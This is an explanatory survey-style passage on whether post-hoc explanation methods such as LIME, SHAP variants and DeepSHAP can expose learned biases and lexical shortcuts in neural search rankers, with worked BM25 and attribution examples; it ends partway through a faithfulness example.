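# Do post-hoc explanations reveal learned biases in neural ranking models?

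## Neural rankers and what it means for one to have learned a bias

A neural ranking model, or neural ranker, is a neural network that a search engine uses to order its results. It takes a query and a document and computes a relevance score, and the engine lists documents from the highest score to the lowest. A "document" is any unit of text the engine can return, even a single paragraph. Developers don't write the scoring rules by hand. They fit the network's parameters, often more than a hundred million of them, to examples of queries paired with passages that people judged relevant. The ranker can learn any regularity that helps reproduce those judgements, including ones the developers never noticed.

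A post-hoc explanation describes the behaviour of an already trained ranker without changing it, often as just a list of words with weights. Researchers hope these explanations will show which words a ranker rewards and whether those rewards are justified. The survey *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for concern. Records of how people use search engines can carry biases about gender and ethnicity into the results, and large pretrained models can learn shortcuts, which are patterns that produce correct results for the wrong reasons. How much an explanation can reveal about either problem depends on how the ranker computes its scores and on what someone means by calling it biased, since the word can refer to several quite different claims.

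### Two-stage search and BM25

Running a large neural network over every document in a collection takes too long, so search engines usually work in stages. A fast ranker picks candidates from the whole collection, and a slower one scores and reorders only those, a step known as reranking. In *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT*, Nogueira, Yang and colleagues (2019) passed 1,000 candidates from the first stage to a neural reranker, and the best 50 of those to a second, slower one. A reranker can only reorder the documents it receives, so a document missing from the results may never have reached the neural ranker. In that case, no explanation of the neural ranker will account for the absence.

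The usual first stage is BM25, a scoring formula from the 1990s that rewards a document for containing the query's words, and more so when those words are rare. *Injecting the BM25 Score as Text Improves BERT-Based Re-rankers* (2023) gives it in this form:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d} w_t\cdot\frac{tf_{t,d}}{tf_{t,d}+k_1\left((1-b)+b\,\frac{|d|}{l}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words *t* that the query *q* and the document *d* share. $tf_{t,d}$ is the number of times *t* occurs in *d*, $|d|$ is the document's length, and $l$ is the average document length in the collection. The operator sets the constants $k_1$ and $b$. The weight $w_t$ measures how rare the word is. Without relevance judgements, it is $\ln\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$ for a word that occurs in $n$ of the collection's $N$ documents.

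Suppose the query is *bicycle chain rust* and a twenty-word document reads, "This guide shows how to clean a chain: soak the chain in vinegar overnight, then brush the loose rust away." The collection holds a million documents with an average length of 50 words, and 10,000 contain "chain", 2,000 contain "rust" and 5,000 contain "bicycle". The weight of "chain" is 4.595 and that of "rust" is 6.212. With $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$, the length correction in the denominator is 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 20/50) = 0.66. "Chain" occurs twice and contributes 4.595 × 2/2.66 = 3.455. "Rust" occurs once and contributes 6.212 × 1/1.66 = 3.742. "Bicycle" does not occur and contributes nothing, so the document scores 7.197.

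Under this formula, each repetition of a word adds less to the score. A single "chain" would have contributed 2.768, the second adds about 0.69, and further repetitions can't raise the total contribution above 4.595. Each word contributes separately, so anyone can see why the document scored 7.197. Words outside the query add nothing. If an editor changes "guide" to "page", the document is still twenty words long and still scores 7.197. If the editor changes "loose" to "bicycle" instead, the score rises to 10.386. BM25's strong preference for "bicycle" here is easy to see, and nobody would object to it.

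BM25 is transparent, but it matches only the words themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a query with "car", which adds nothing to the BM25 score of a document that has only "automobile". Neural rankers exist largely to match different words with similar meanings.

### How neural rankers compute a score

Most of the rankers in the explanation literature build on BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018 and trained to fill in words hidden from a text. A cross-encoder joins the query and the document into one sequence and feeds it through BERT. Each layer recomputes the vector that represents each word, using all the other words in both the query and the document. After the last layer, a linear layer converts the vector of a special marker at the start of the sequence into one number. monoBERT, the cross-encoder of Nogueira and colleagues,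 turns that number into a probability that the document is relevant.

The gain over BM25 was large. Nogueira and colleagues tested monoBERT on MS MARCO, a collection of about half a million questions from Bing search logs and 8.8 million short web passages, with human relevance judgements. Its official measure is the average, across questions, of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage in the top ten. On a scale where 100 means that a relevant passage always comes first, monoBERT scored 36.5 on the development questions and Microsoft's BM25 baseline scored 16.7. In *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?* (2022), a cross-encoder likewise reranked BM25's top 1,000 passages on a public evaluation from 2020 and scored better on every measure in the comparison. The paper also cites earlier studies in which exact matches between query and document still seemed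 to matter a good deal to BERT rankers, so the newer models have not abandoned word matching. Their other computations are harder to inspect. A cross-encoder has no separate number for "chain" like the 3.455 in BM25, because every layer mixes the word's vector with all the others.

Some rerankers compare documents in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. duoBERT, the slowest stage in the system of Nogueira and colleagues, reads the query with two candidates and returns the probability that the first is more relevant. Fifty candidates make 2,450 ordered pairs. A simple rule, such as adding up each document's probabilities, turns the comparisons into a final ranking. A document's total therefore depends on which other candidates are in the pool.

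A dense retriever encodes the query and the document separately. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, used one BERT network to turn the question into a vector of 768 numbers and another to turn each passage into a vector of the same length. The score is the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The passage vectors do not depend on the question, so the system can compute them in advance, as Karpukhin and colleagues did for 21 million Wikipedia passages. Their example of a question that benefits from dense retrieval is "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage that calls Sauron a villain answers it without containing "bad guy", and a retriever that has learned to place "villain" and "bad guy" near each other can find it. However, the individual entries of these vectors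 have no readable meaning.

SPLADE, a learned sparse model, also computes separate vectors, but each entry in them belongs to a word or word fragment. Here the part of BERT that fills in hidden words does the work. At each position of a text, it assigns a raw value to every entry in the vocabulary, so that the position holding "bicycle" will probably give a high value to "bike" as well. Formal, Lassance and colleagues (2021), in *SPLADE v2*, presented the model's second version, in which vocabulary entry *j* receives the weight

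$$w_j=\max_i\,\log\bigl(1+\max(0,\,w_{ij})\bigr)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the raw value for entry *j* at position *i*. Negative values become zero. The logarithm damps large ones: a raw value of 3 gives 1.39 and a raw value of 30 gives only 3.43. The outer maximum keeps the strongest signal from any position, whereas the first version of SPLADE added the positions up, as *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025) recounts. The score is again a dot product, the sum over the vocabulary of query weight times document weight. During training a penalty on entries with a high average weight drives most of them to zero; hence "sparse". A reader can therefore see that "bike" contributed so much to a score. Why "bike" received that weight in this text is as hidden as anything in a cross-encoder.

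Researchers first tried their explanation methods on two older models, the Deep Relevance Matching Model (DRMM) and the Dual Embedding Space Model (DESM). DRMM compares the vector of each query word with the vectors of all the document's words and sorts the similarities into a histogram for each query word. A small network then turns the histograms into a score. DESM, which has no such network, learns two sets of word vectors from unlabelled text. It scores a document by the average similarity between the query words' vectors from one set and the centre of the document words' vectors from the other.

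More recently, developers have used large language models to rerank passages. They can prompt the model with the query and one passage and use the probability of the answer "yes" as a score, or they can give it a batch of passages and have it write out the order, which gives no score. Large language models are also used in the first stage. *PROSPER* (2026) builds a sparse retriever for product search on the SPLADE design, replacing BERT with a large language model.

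### What the rankers learn from

Training starts from queries with passages marked as relevant or non-relevant. The MS MARCO passage-ranking task supplies about 500,000 relevant pairs and 400 million non-relevant ones. Nogueira and colleagues drew equal numbers of each into every training batch so that monoBERT would not learn to label every passage non-relevant. Training minimizes a loss, which is $-\log s$ for a relevant passage and $-\log(1-s)$ for a non-relevant one, where $s$ is the probability of relevance that the ranker assigns. A relevant passage scored 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 and a non-relevant passage scored 0.8 has a loss of 1.61, so training changes the parameters mostly in response to the second passage.

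Dense and sparse retrievers usually learn by contrast instead. For a question *q* with one relevant passage $p^+$ and non-relevant passages $p^-_1,\dots,p^-_n$, Karpukhin and colleagues minimise

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,p^+)}+\sum_{j}e^{s(q,p^-_j)}}$$

and *Rescaling MLM-Head for Neural Sparse Retrieval* (2026) sets out a close relative of this loss for SPLADE. Only differences between scores matter in it. Add 5 to every score for one question and the loss does not move. The score of a ranker trained in this way therefore has no meaning by itself, and an explanation of "why this passage scored 9.3" is really about why it scored higher or lower than something else.

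Developers can also train one ranker on the scores of another. *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* describes a variant of SPLADE that learned to reproduce a cross-encoder's scores for new triples of query, relevant passage and non-relevant passage. Presumably a ranker trained this way can also acquire the other ranker's word preferences, even if the labelled data would not have taught them.

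The source of the training examples affects which words predict relevance. For three of their five question sets, Karpukhin and colleagues had answers but no marked passages, so they treated the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer as relevant. This favours passages that repeat the question's words. Their non-relevant passages have the opposite effect, because for each question they included one that BM25 ranked high but that did not contain the answer. The other non-relevant passages were relevant ones for other questions in the same batch of 128. They also trained on SQuAD, whose annotators wrote questions while looking at the passage and so tended to reuse its wording. On SQuAD, BM25 put a passage with the answer in its top twenty for 68.8% of questions, compared with 63.2% for the dense retriever. On questions that people had typed into Google, BM25 did so for 59.1% and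 the dense retriever for 78.4%. Karpukhin and colleagues attributed the SQuAD result partly to the shared wording and partly to the small number of articles the set was drawn from.

Relevance labels are also incomplete. The development questions in MS MARCO have on average one passage each marked as relevant, out of 8.8 million, and researchers commonly treat every unmarked passage as non-relevant, although some surely answer the question. A ranker trained on such data learns what distinguishes marked passages from unmarked ones, which is close to relevance but not the same.

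### Kinds of explanation, and what each needs from the ranker

BM25 is considered interpretable by design because a person can follow its calculation without further explanation. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, also put sparse linear models and decision trees in this class, though they concede that which models belong in it is debatable. According to Anand and colleagues, most attempts to build neural rankers that are interpretable by design have produced models that are only partly interpretable. In SPLADE, for example, a person can read the term weights but can't tell why the model assigned them.

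Other rankers need post-hoc explanations. Many of these are surrogates, which are simple, readable models fitted to imitate the ranker. Others assign importance to parts of the input, or show a slightly altered document that the ranker treats differently. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that people should prefer interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. Anand and colleagues acknowledge the worry behind her argument, that after a post-hoc explanation it often remains unclear how much of the model's behaviour anyone has understood.

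A local explanation covers a single query or document, while a global explanation is meant to hold for all or nearly all of them. For example, Saha and colleagues explain that an older family of rankers, based on word probabilities, favours short documents more with one way of smoothing those probabilities than with another. This explanation is global because it predicts how the rankers will behave on new queries, which a local explanation is not meant to do.

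Local explanations of rankers can be further divided into pointwise, pairwise and listwise explanations. *RankingSHAP* (2024) attributes this to a ranking involving many decisions even for one query, whereas explanation methods were first developed for tasks with one decision, such as labeling an image. A pointwise explanation addresses why one document received its score, usually by giving words positive or negative weights. A pairwise explanation addresses why the ranker put one document above another. A listwise explanation tries to account for the whole top of the list at once, for instance with an expanded query that would make BM25 return nearly the same order.

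Saha, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compare two documents for the query "exons definition biology" in *ir_explain*, a software library that implements all of these. The first document contains "definition" 7 times and "biology" once, while the second contains them 56 and 25 times. But the query's words are on average about 281 words apart in the first document and about 2,960 apart in the second, and under a well-known retrieval principle, the document in which they are closer together should rank higher. If a neural ranker puts the first document on top, that principle could explain why, but the ranker could also produce the same order without being sensitive to distance at all.

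How a ranker can be explained also depends on what it outputs. Singh and Anand (2018), in *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling*, distinguish two situations in which the investigator can't see inside the ranker. Under weak agnosticism, the easier case, the investigator can submit any query with any document, including invented texts, and get a score back. Under strong agnosticism, the investigator sees only the order of the results. Pointwise methods that delete words and measure the change in score need the first kind of access. Pairwise and listwise explanations can work from the order alone, which is all that a language model provides when it writes out a ranked list.

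The ranked order alone doesn't show every change in score. If changing one word lowers a document's score by 0.5, the order stays the same unless the document falls below another. Most published methods assume access to the scores. Methods that use gradients (how much the score would respond to a tiny change in each input) or activations (the numbers computed inside the network) also need the model's parameters. Anand and colleagues place access to the training data in this most open category too, though outsiders seldom have that access for a commercial search engine.

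### Five claims in one word

A person who looks at an explanation and concludes that "the ranker is biased" may mean any of the following:

1. A word changed this score.
2. The ranker prefers the word across contexts.
3. The preference is a shortcut.
4. The preference came from particular training data.
5. The people who trained the ranker wanted it.

The document about the bicycle chain can show how much these differ. In an otherwise identical copy, "page" replaces "guide", so the text begins "This page shows how to clean a chain". BM25 gives both versions 7.197. A cross-encoder might give the "guide" version 6.2 and the "page" version 5.7 (these figures, like the documents, are invented).

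The swap caused the 0.5 difference, because nothing else differed between the texts and the ranker gives the same text the same score each time. Either "guide" raised the score or "page" lowered it, or both may have happened, and the tester would have to try words like "article" or "note" in the same place to find out. A searcher may not notice the change, since it affects the order of results only if another document scores between 5.7 and 6.2.

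To claim that the ranker prefers "guide" across contexts, the tester must make the swap in many documents and for many queries, then report how often the score rises and by how much. In BM25, one document would nearly have been enough, because the formula treats each word separately. In a cross-encoder, a word's effect on the score can depend on the rest of the document and on the query. In a document about mountaineering, "guide" means a person, and replacing it with "page" makes nonsense of the sentence. For a query about the history of the bicycle chain, the word may have no effect. Kim, Rahimi and Allan (2024) argue in *Discovering Biases in Information Retrieval Models Using Relevance Thesaurus as Global Explanation* that the weight a local explanation gives to a word may depend heavily on the text around it, so one cannot tell whether the word would match the query elsewhere. A preference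 that holds for how-to questions could also disappear in the average over all of Bing's traffic, so a claim about a preference "across contexts" must state which contexts it covers.

A preference for "guide" that holds up over a thousand how-to questions could still be sensible. A good ranker should consistently lower the score when "ruin" replaces "clean" in the chain document or any similar one, because the text no longer answers the query. A lexical shortcut, by contrast, raises the score whether or not the document answers the query. To test for one, the tester needs a pair of documents that don't answer it, such as "This guide lists the price of every steel chain in our shop" and the same sentence with "page" in place of "guide". If those score 2.1 and 1.6, "guide" adds as much to the score of a useless document as to that of a useful one, and the word is acting as a shortcut. If both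 score 1.6, the ranker rewards "guide" only in documents that answer the query, so the word isn't a shortcut. Even if it is one, the damage may be small. The cleaning instructions without "guide" still outscore the price list with it by 3.6 points, so the shortcut would decide only between documents that the ranker already scored about equally.

None of these tests involves the training data. Even finding that "guide" is unusually common in MS MARCO's relevant passages for how-to questions would not settle where the preference came from. MonoBERT had already been trained on Wikipedia and a large corpus of books, and then on the unlabelled text of MS MARCO, before Nogueira and colleagues trained it on any relevance judgements. The preference might stem from any of those stages, or from the way the developers picked non-relevant passages. The most direct evidence would be a second ranker, trained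 by the same recipe on data with the association removed, that no longer showed the preference. Singh and Anand imagine a ranker whose explanation for the query "afghan flag" contains "war", "soldier" and "conflict", and remark that it seems to have learned from a period when the war was prominent. That is plausible, but the terms alone cannot confirm it.

Evidence of what the trainers wanted lies in documents and decisions outside the ranker. Karpukhin and colleagues left SQuAD out when they combined their question sets to train a single retriever, and wrote that it would introduce unwanted bias because its questions came from so few Wikipedia articles. Probing the retriever could not recover that reason. A ranker can learn things from its data that nobody intended and fail to learn what somebody did intend, so even proof that the bonus for "guide" came from MS MARCO's labels would be little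 evidence of what the people who chose MS MARCO wanted.

An unwanted preference can be statistically sound. If "guide" occurs in 6% of relevant passages and 3% of non-relevant ones, and the rest of the text carries no overlapping information, then seeing the word doubles the odds of relevance. A ranker trained to estimate probabilities lowers its loss by adding about 0.7, the natural logarithm of 2, to the log-odds of any passage that contains it. This bonus will improve results on test questions from the same source, but it also lets any shop move up the ranking by calling its price list a guide. Kim and colleagues similarly accept that a ranker may connect the query word "car" with brand names, but say it should not strongly favour one brand over another when everything else is equal. The usual measures of ranking quality do not reveal such a preference, and if the test questions share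 the association, removing the preference will lower measured quality.

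## Scoring the words of a single document

The most direct way to find out whether a word changed a document's score is to delete it and run the ranker again. Suppose a cross-encoder gives a document containing "ford" and "garage" a score of 4.0 for the query "car repair". The score falls to 3.4 without "ford", to 2.8 without "garage", and to 2.0 without either word. So "ford" adds 0.6 when "garage" is present and 0.8 when it is absent. Word attribution methods reduce differences like these to one number per word. Their results vary because they compare different versions of the document and give some versions more weight than others.

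### LIME and its versions for rankers

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME in 2016 to explain classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes such as "spam" and "not spam". For a text, the procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the document, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
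4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from the words that remain, and read its coefficients as the importance of the words.

Following the general form in Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan (2023), in *Rank-LIME*, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Bigl(s(z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr)^2+\Omega(w),\qquad \pi(z)=e^{-\Delta(z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if a copy still contains word *i* and 0 otherwise, $s(z)$ is the model's output for the copy, and $\Delta(z)$ is the copy's distance from the original. The penalty $\Omega(w)$ keeps the linear model simple.

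With only two words to delete, the car repair document has four copies, counting the original. If the original has a weight of 1, the copies missing one word have 0.5 each, and the copy missing both has 0.1, the best fit without the penalty is 2.13 + 0.64 for "ford" + 1.24 for "garage". The 0.64 lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and is closer to 0.6 because copies near the original count most. If all four copies counted equally, "ford" would get 0.70. The weights depend on σ, which the user sets, so the user has some influence over the answer.

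LIME expects the model to output the probability of a class, and many rankers output an unbounded score. Singh and Anand (2019), in *EXS*, a search system with built-in explanations, offered three ways to turn the score of a shortened copy into a probability of relevance. The first gives the copy 1 if it outscores the document at rank *k* and 0 otherwise. The second divides the copy's score by that of the top document, with a ceiling of 1. The third uses the rank the copy would have had and computes 1 − rank/*k*, or 0 if the copy fails to outscore the document at rank *k*. Suppose the top document for "car repair" scores 5.0 and the tenth scores 3.0, and that the full text ranks fourth and the copy without "ford" seventh. With *k* = 10, the labels are:

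| Copy | Score | Top-10 label | Score label | Rank label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 4.0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| Without "ford" | 3.4 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.3 |
| Without "garage" | 2.8 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Without either | 2.0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

A linear model can reproduce the top-10 labels from "garage" alone, so "ford" may get no weight, even though it raises the score in every comparison. Ranks have a similar problem. As *TRIVEA* (2023) points out, an item already in first place can only stay there or fall, so an edit that raises its score doesn't change its rank. The score label preserves small effects but depends on where the ranker's scale starts. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the ranking, but it shrinks the gap that "ford" makes from 0.12 to 0.06.

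EXS trains a linear classifier on 2,000 copies and shows its weights as a bar chart. To explain why document A outranks document B, it uses B's score as the threshold for the first kind of label. To show how the ranker interprets a query, it adds up each word's weights over the top *k* documents. Singh and Anand tried it on DRMM with the query "Rail Strikes" and a collection of news articles. For one article, "unrest" and "walkouts" counted towards relevance and "jimmy" counted against it. The weight for "jimmy" describes only that article, so it doesn't show that the ranker penalises the first name in general. Singh and Anand offered the case as an anecdote and didn't measure how accurate the weights were.

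LIRME, which Verma and Ganguly published in 2019, fits the linear model to changes in the score and so needs no relevance labels. According to *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* (2022), LIRME's penalty is proportional to the absolute size of the coefficients, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Verma and Ganguly proposed a measure of correctness that is higher when the explanation gives large weights to words typical of relevant documents. Saha and colleagues consider this ground truth far too simple. It is especially unsuitable for finding biases, because an explanation that correctly exposed a ranker's reliance on an irrelevant brand name would score lower for doing so.

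Rank-LIME explains the order of a whole list. It changes how often words occur in the query and in all the listed documents, reruns the ranker, and fits one set of word weights to reproduce the ranker's order. Since an order has no squared error, the fit uses a smooth approximation to a measure of ranking quality. To test fidelity, Chowdhury and colleagues ranked ten documents by the sum of their words' weights and compared the result with the ranker's own order using Kendall's tau, which is the share of document pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For a BERT cross-encoder on 50 MS MARCO queries, Rank-LIME reached 0.47, compared with 0.42 for the best adaptation of EXS and 0.19 for random weights. Without ties, 0.47 means that about 74% of the pairs were in the right order. For BM25, Rank-LIME reached only 0.61. BM25's score is a sum over query words, so some of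 the missing fidelity must come from the explanation method, which kept just eight words per query. Even high fidelity would not prove that the ranker uses the words in the explanation.

### Shapley values and what they share out

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the words of a document one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much each word changes the result when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is the average of those changes. For a set *M* of *m* words and a function *v* that gives a value to any subset, it is

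$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq M\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

If *v* is the document's score, "ford" gets (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7 and "garage" gets (1.4 + 1.2)/2 = 1.3. These add up to 2.0, exactly the difference in score between the full text and the text without either word. LIME's coefficients of 0.64 and 1.24 add up to 1.88, because they need not match that difference. Calculating Shapley values exactly is rarely possible, since even twenty words have over a million subsets. SHAP, a widely used family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates the values from a sample of these subsets. One of these methods, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does, but uses weights that make the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

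Explaining a ranking this way requires first reducing it to a number. *RankingSHAP* uses Kendall's tau between the original order and the order that remains when the same features are masked in all documents. A feature's score therefore reflects how much it helps preserve the original order. In one test, a simple program ranked job candidates who all met the minimum requirements. Ordinary SHAP, applied to each candidate's score, rated the requirements as the most important feature, although they could not affect the order of these candidates. RankingSHAP gave them a value near zero. Similarly, if "ford" added 0.6 to the score of every document in a search's top ten, a listwise explanation would give the word almost no credit, even if it was the reason those documents had reached the top ten.

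*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) divides NDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality, among words. NDCG adds up the documents' relevance scores, each divided by the logarithm of the document's rank plus one, and then divides this sum by the sum for the best possible order. Where human judgements are missing, RankSHAP infers relevance from the ranker's own scores. The original order then has an NDCG of 1 by construction, and a word gets credit for helping to restore that order, much as in RankingSHAP. With human judgements, however, a word that moves irrelevant documents up the list would tend to get a negative value, which would be useful for finding harmful preferences.

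The two papers disagree about whether RankingSHAP keeps the desirable properties of Shapley values, such as the guarantee that the credits add up to the total. *RankingSHAP* treats the ranker and the tau calculation as one function with a single output and applies SHAP to it, so the properties hold for that output. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the method violates all of them, but they analyse a different computation, a reconstruction that compares the surrogate's order with the ranker's inside the fitting loss. Their objection therefore does not seem to apply to the method as *RankingSHAP* defines it.

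RankSHAP had the highest fidelity in the paper's tests. For the top ten documents of a BERT ranker on MS MARCO, its tau was 0.59, compared with 0.45 for RankingSHAP, 0.41 for Rank-LIME and 0.36 for EXS. With 100 documents, RankSHAP's tau fell to 0.39. The paper's RankSHAP figures for BERT on a second collection, of news articles, match those on MS MARCO to two decimals. The figures for T5, another neural ranker, also match across the two collections. This may be a copying error. In a user study, 30 participants used the word weights to put five passages in order. Their agreement with the ranker was 0.56 with RankSHAP, 0.52 with RankingSHAP and 0.23 with random weights. The agreement with random weights suggests that participants also used what they already knew about the topic.

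*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows that Shapley values can mislead even when calculated exactly. One of its example models has two features, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when it is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the output. SHAP assigns credit using the expected output given the known features, which is 0.75 with neither, 1 with the first, 1.25 with the second and 1 with both. The first feature therefore gets (0.25 − 0.25)/2 = 0, and the second gets (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the use of expected output, not to the Shapley formula. They propose replacing the expected output with a quantity that is 1 if a set of features guarantees the output and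 0 otherwise. On eleven datasets, the average overlap between the two methods' lists of top features ranged from 0 to 0.84, where 1 means identical lists.

None of those models is a ranker, but the same arithmetic works for deleted words. If 0 means that a word is missing and we divide the score itself between the words, the first word gets 0.5 and the second gets 1.0. But deleting the second word from the full text doesn't change the score, and deleting the first raises it by 0.5. The averages are correct, because the second word matters a great deal in texts without the first. However, someone who reads the 0.5 as the benefit of having the first word in this document will get even the sign wrong.

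### From an attribution to a preference

Deleting "ford" lowered the car repair document's score by 0.6, so the attribution of "ford" is 0.6. If replacing "ford" with "honda" gives a score of 3.9, the ranker's preference for "ford" over "honda" in this sentence is only 0.1. Either brand would add the other 0.5, perhaps because any make of car suggests that the document is about cars. If the version with "honda" had scored 3.0, the preference would have been 1.0 and the attribution would still have been 0.6. Showing a bias between brands requires a comparison with the other brand in the same place, but the attribution compares the document with a version that names no brand.

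DeepSHAP makes the choice of comparison explicit. It requires access to the network, because it compares the activations that a document produces with those that a reference input produces and traces the difference back to individual words. For images, the usual reference is a plain black picture, and text has no obvious equivalent. Fernando, Singh and Anand (2019), in *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, tried five references:

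- a document made of tokens outside the model's vocabulary;
- words that are common throughout the collection;
- words with a low likelihood under a language model of the query's top 1,000 results;
- a random document from outside those results;
- a random document from near the bottom of them.

They explained three rankers, DRMM, MatchPyramid and PACRR-DRMM. MatchPyramid looks for patterns in a grid of similarities between query words and document words, and PACRR-DRMM combines such a grid with parts of DRMM. They used 50 difficult queries on news articles and the top three documents for each query. The sets of explanation words from different references mostly overlapped by less than 50%. For the query "cult lifestyles" and an article about clashes at a Nigerian university, the top ten words included "cult", "style", "elite" and "saloon" with the low-likelihood reference, and "cult", "numbers",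 "english" and "college" with the document from near the bottom of the results. Only "cult" appeared in both lists.

Fernando and colleagues then checked how many of LIME's ten most important words appeared among DeepSHAP's top 50. Depending on the reference, the share was 64–89% for DRMM, 76–80% for MatchPyramid and 58–64% for PACRR-DRMM. No reference was best for all three. The test is lenient because it accepts a match anywhere in the top 50 and ignores whether a word counted for or against relevance, so two explanations could agree perfectly while disagreeing about which words raise a document's score. Fernando and colleagues had no ground truth and used LIME as a stand-in because its linear model predicted the rankers' behaviour on shortened copies with over 90% accuracy. Where DeepSHAP and LIME differ, the study cannot show which is wrong, and both may be correct about different comparisons.

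### Comparing rankers by how well one method explains them

Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers*, kept the explanation method the same and varied the ranker. They masked parts of each document, recorded the relative change in its score, and took the parts that mattered most as the document's "rationale". They then reduced every top-ranked document to its rationale, reranked these rationales with the same ranker, and measured the correlation between the new order and the old. They call the average over queries the mean rank correlation (MRC).

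The test used 54 queries on MS MARCO passages. Besides BM25 and two cross-encoders, MonoT5 and MonoElectra, it included ColBERT, which compares query and document word by word, and TCT-ColBERT, a dense retriever trained to imitate ColBERT. The results for the top ten passages were:

| Ranker | NDCG | MRC, one sentence | MRC, six five-word windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.491 | 0.400 | 0.303 |
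| ColBERT | 0.690 | 0.450 | 0.279 |
| TCT-ColBERT | 0.690 | 0.294 | 0.193 |
| MonoT5 | 0.713 | 0.348 | 0.184 |
| MonoElectra | 0.746 | 0.417 | 0.264 |

The ranker with the highest NDCG did not have the highest MRC, and the two measures were only weakly related across individual queries. Pandian and colleagues write that explanations for BM25 are mostly more consistent than those for neural rankers, but their figures support this only for the word windows in the top ten. With whole sentences, ColBERT and MonoElectra do better than BM25, and on longer documents BM25 has the lowest MRC.

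BM25's results also raise doubts about MRC as a measure of explainability. Anyone can calculate a BM25 score by hand, yet its MRC never exceeds 0.40 here. One likely reason is that shortening a passage changes its length and word counts, both of which enter the formula. MRC therefore reflects how a ranker treats fragments more than how well a person could understand the ranker. MRC also usually rises as the rationales get longer, because the fragments become more like the full text. For passages, the importance of a fragment is the absolute change in score, so a rationale may consist of text that the ranker penalises.

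For the longer documents, Pandian and colleagues also measured how similar the rationales were to passages people had judged relevant. In the top ten, average similarity ranged only from 0.185 for ColBERT to 0.207 for TCT-ColBERT. A low value might mean that the ranker relies on irrelevant text, which would be a sign of a shortcut, or that the masking picked out the wrong text.

### Limits of deleting words

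Neural rankers learn from fluent passages. Deleting "ford" from "we fix any ford in a day" breaks the sentence, so the fall in the score may partly reflect the broken grammar. Pandian and colleagues suggest this kind of sensitivity as one reason whole sentences gave higher MRC than word windows. Rank-LIME, by Chowdhury and colleagues, partly addresses the problem. They estimated from 1,000 training documents which words tend to occur together, then changed word counts in line with those correlations to avoid combinations that would never have appeared in the ranker's training data. However, their method represents a document as a list of word counts, so it can keep "brake" and "pad" together but can't repair a sentence. Replacing a word with another of the same kind usually keeps the sentence intact.

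Some methods also delete words from the query. RankSHAP, by Chowdhury and colleagues, removes a token from the query and the documents at the same time. For example, someone who wants to know where in the knee the anterior cruciate ligament is might search for "ACL location". Without "ACL", the query becomes "location", and the ranker orders the documents for a different question. The credit for "ACL" then combines the word's effect in the documents with the effect of changing the question. EXS avoids this by deleting words only from the document, and Fernando and colleagues likewise kept the query unchanged in their reference inputs. But such explanations can't show how much each query word contributed to the ranking.

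Deleting words from a document can only measure the effect of words it contains. A garage's page may rank low because it never mentions "ford", but an explanation based on deletion cannot include that word. EXS explains a query by adding up word weights over the top results, which brings in more words, but only from documents that already ranked well. Measuring the effect of a missing word requires inserting it into the document.

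Kim and colleagues warn that the weights also depend on the surrounding text. Saha and colleagues found that minor edits to a document could substantially change the explanations from EXS and LIRME. Some of this change may be noise from the random choice of copies, which a larger sample would reduce. The rest may reflect a real difference in a word's effect, since "ford" is worth 0.8 without "garage" and 0.6 with it. Shapley values average over such cases, but only over subsets of the words in the given documents.

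### Conflicting tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model does with a particular input. Unless researchers have planted a shortcut themselves, they have no list of the words a neural ranker really uses, so they test faithfulness indirectly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average squared error in using the explanation's weights to predict how small edits change the output. Sufficiency is the fall in the output when only the top-weighted features remain, and comprehensiveness is the fall when those features are removed. A faithful explanation should score low on the first two and high on the third.

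Their example is a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing a single feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. Three explanations give the features different weights, and the last two tests use the two features with the highest weights:

| Weights | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

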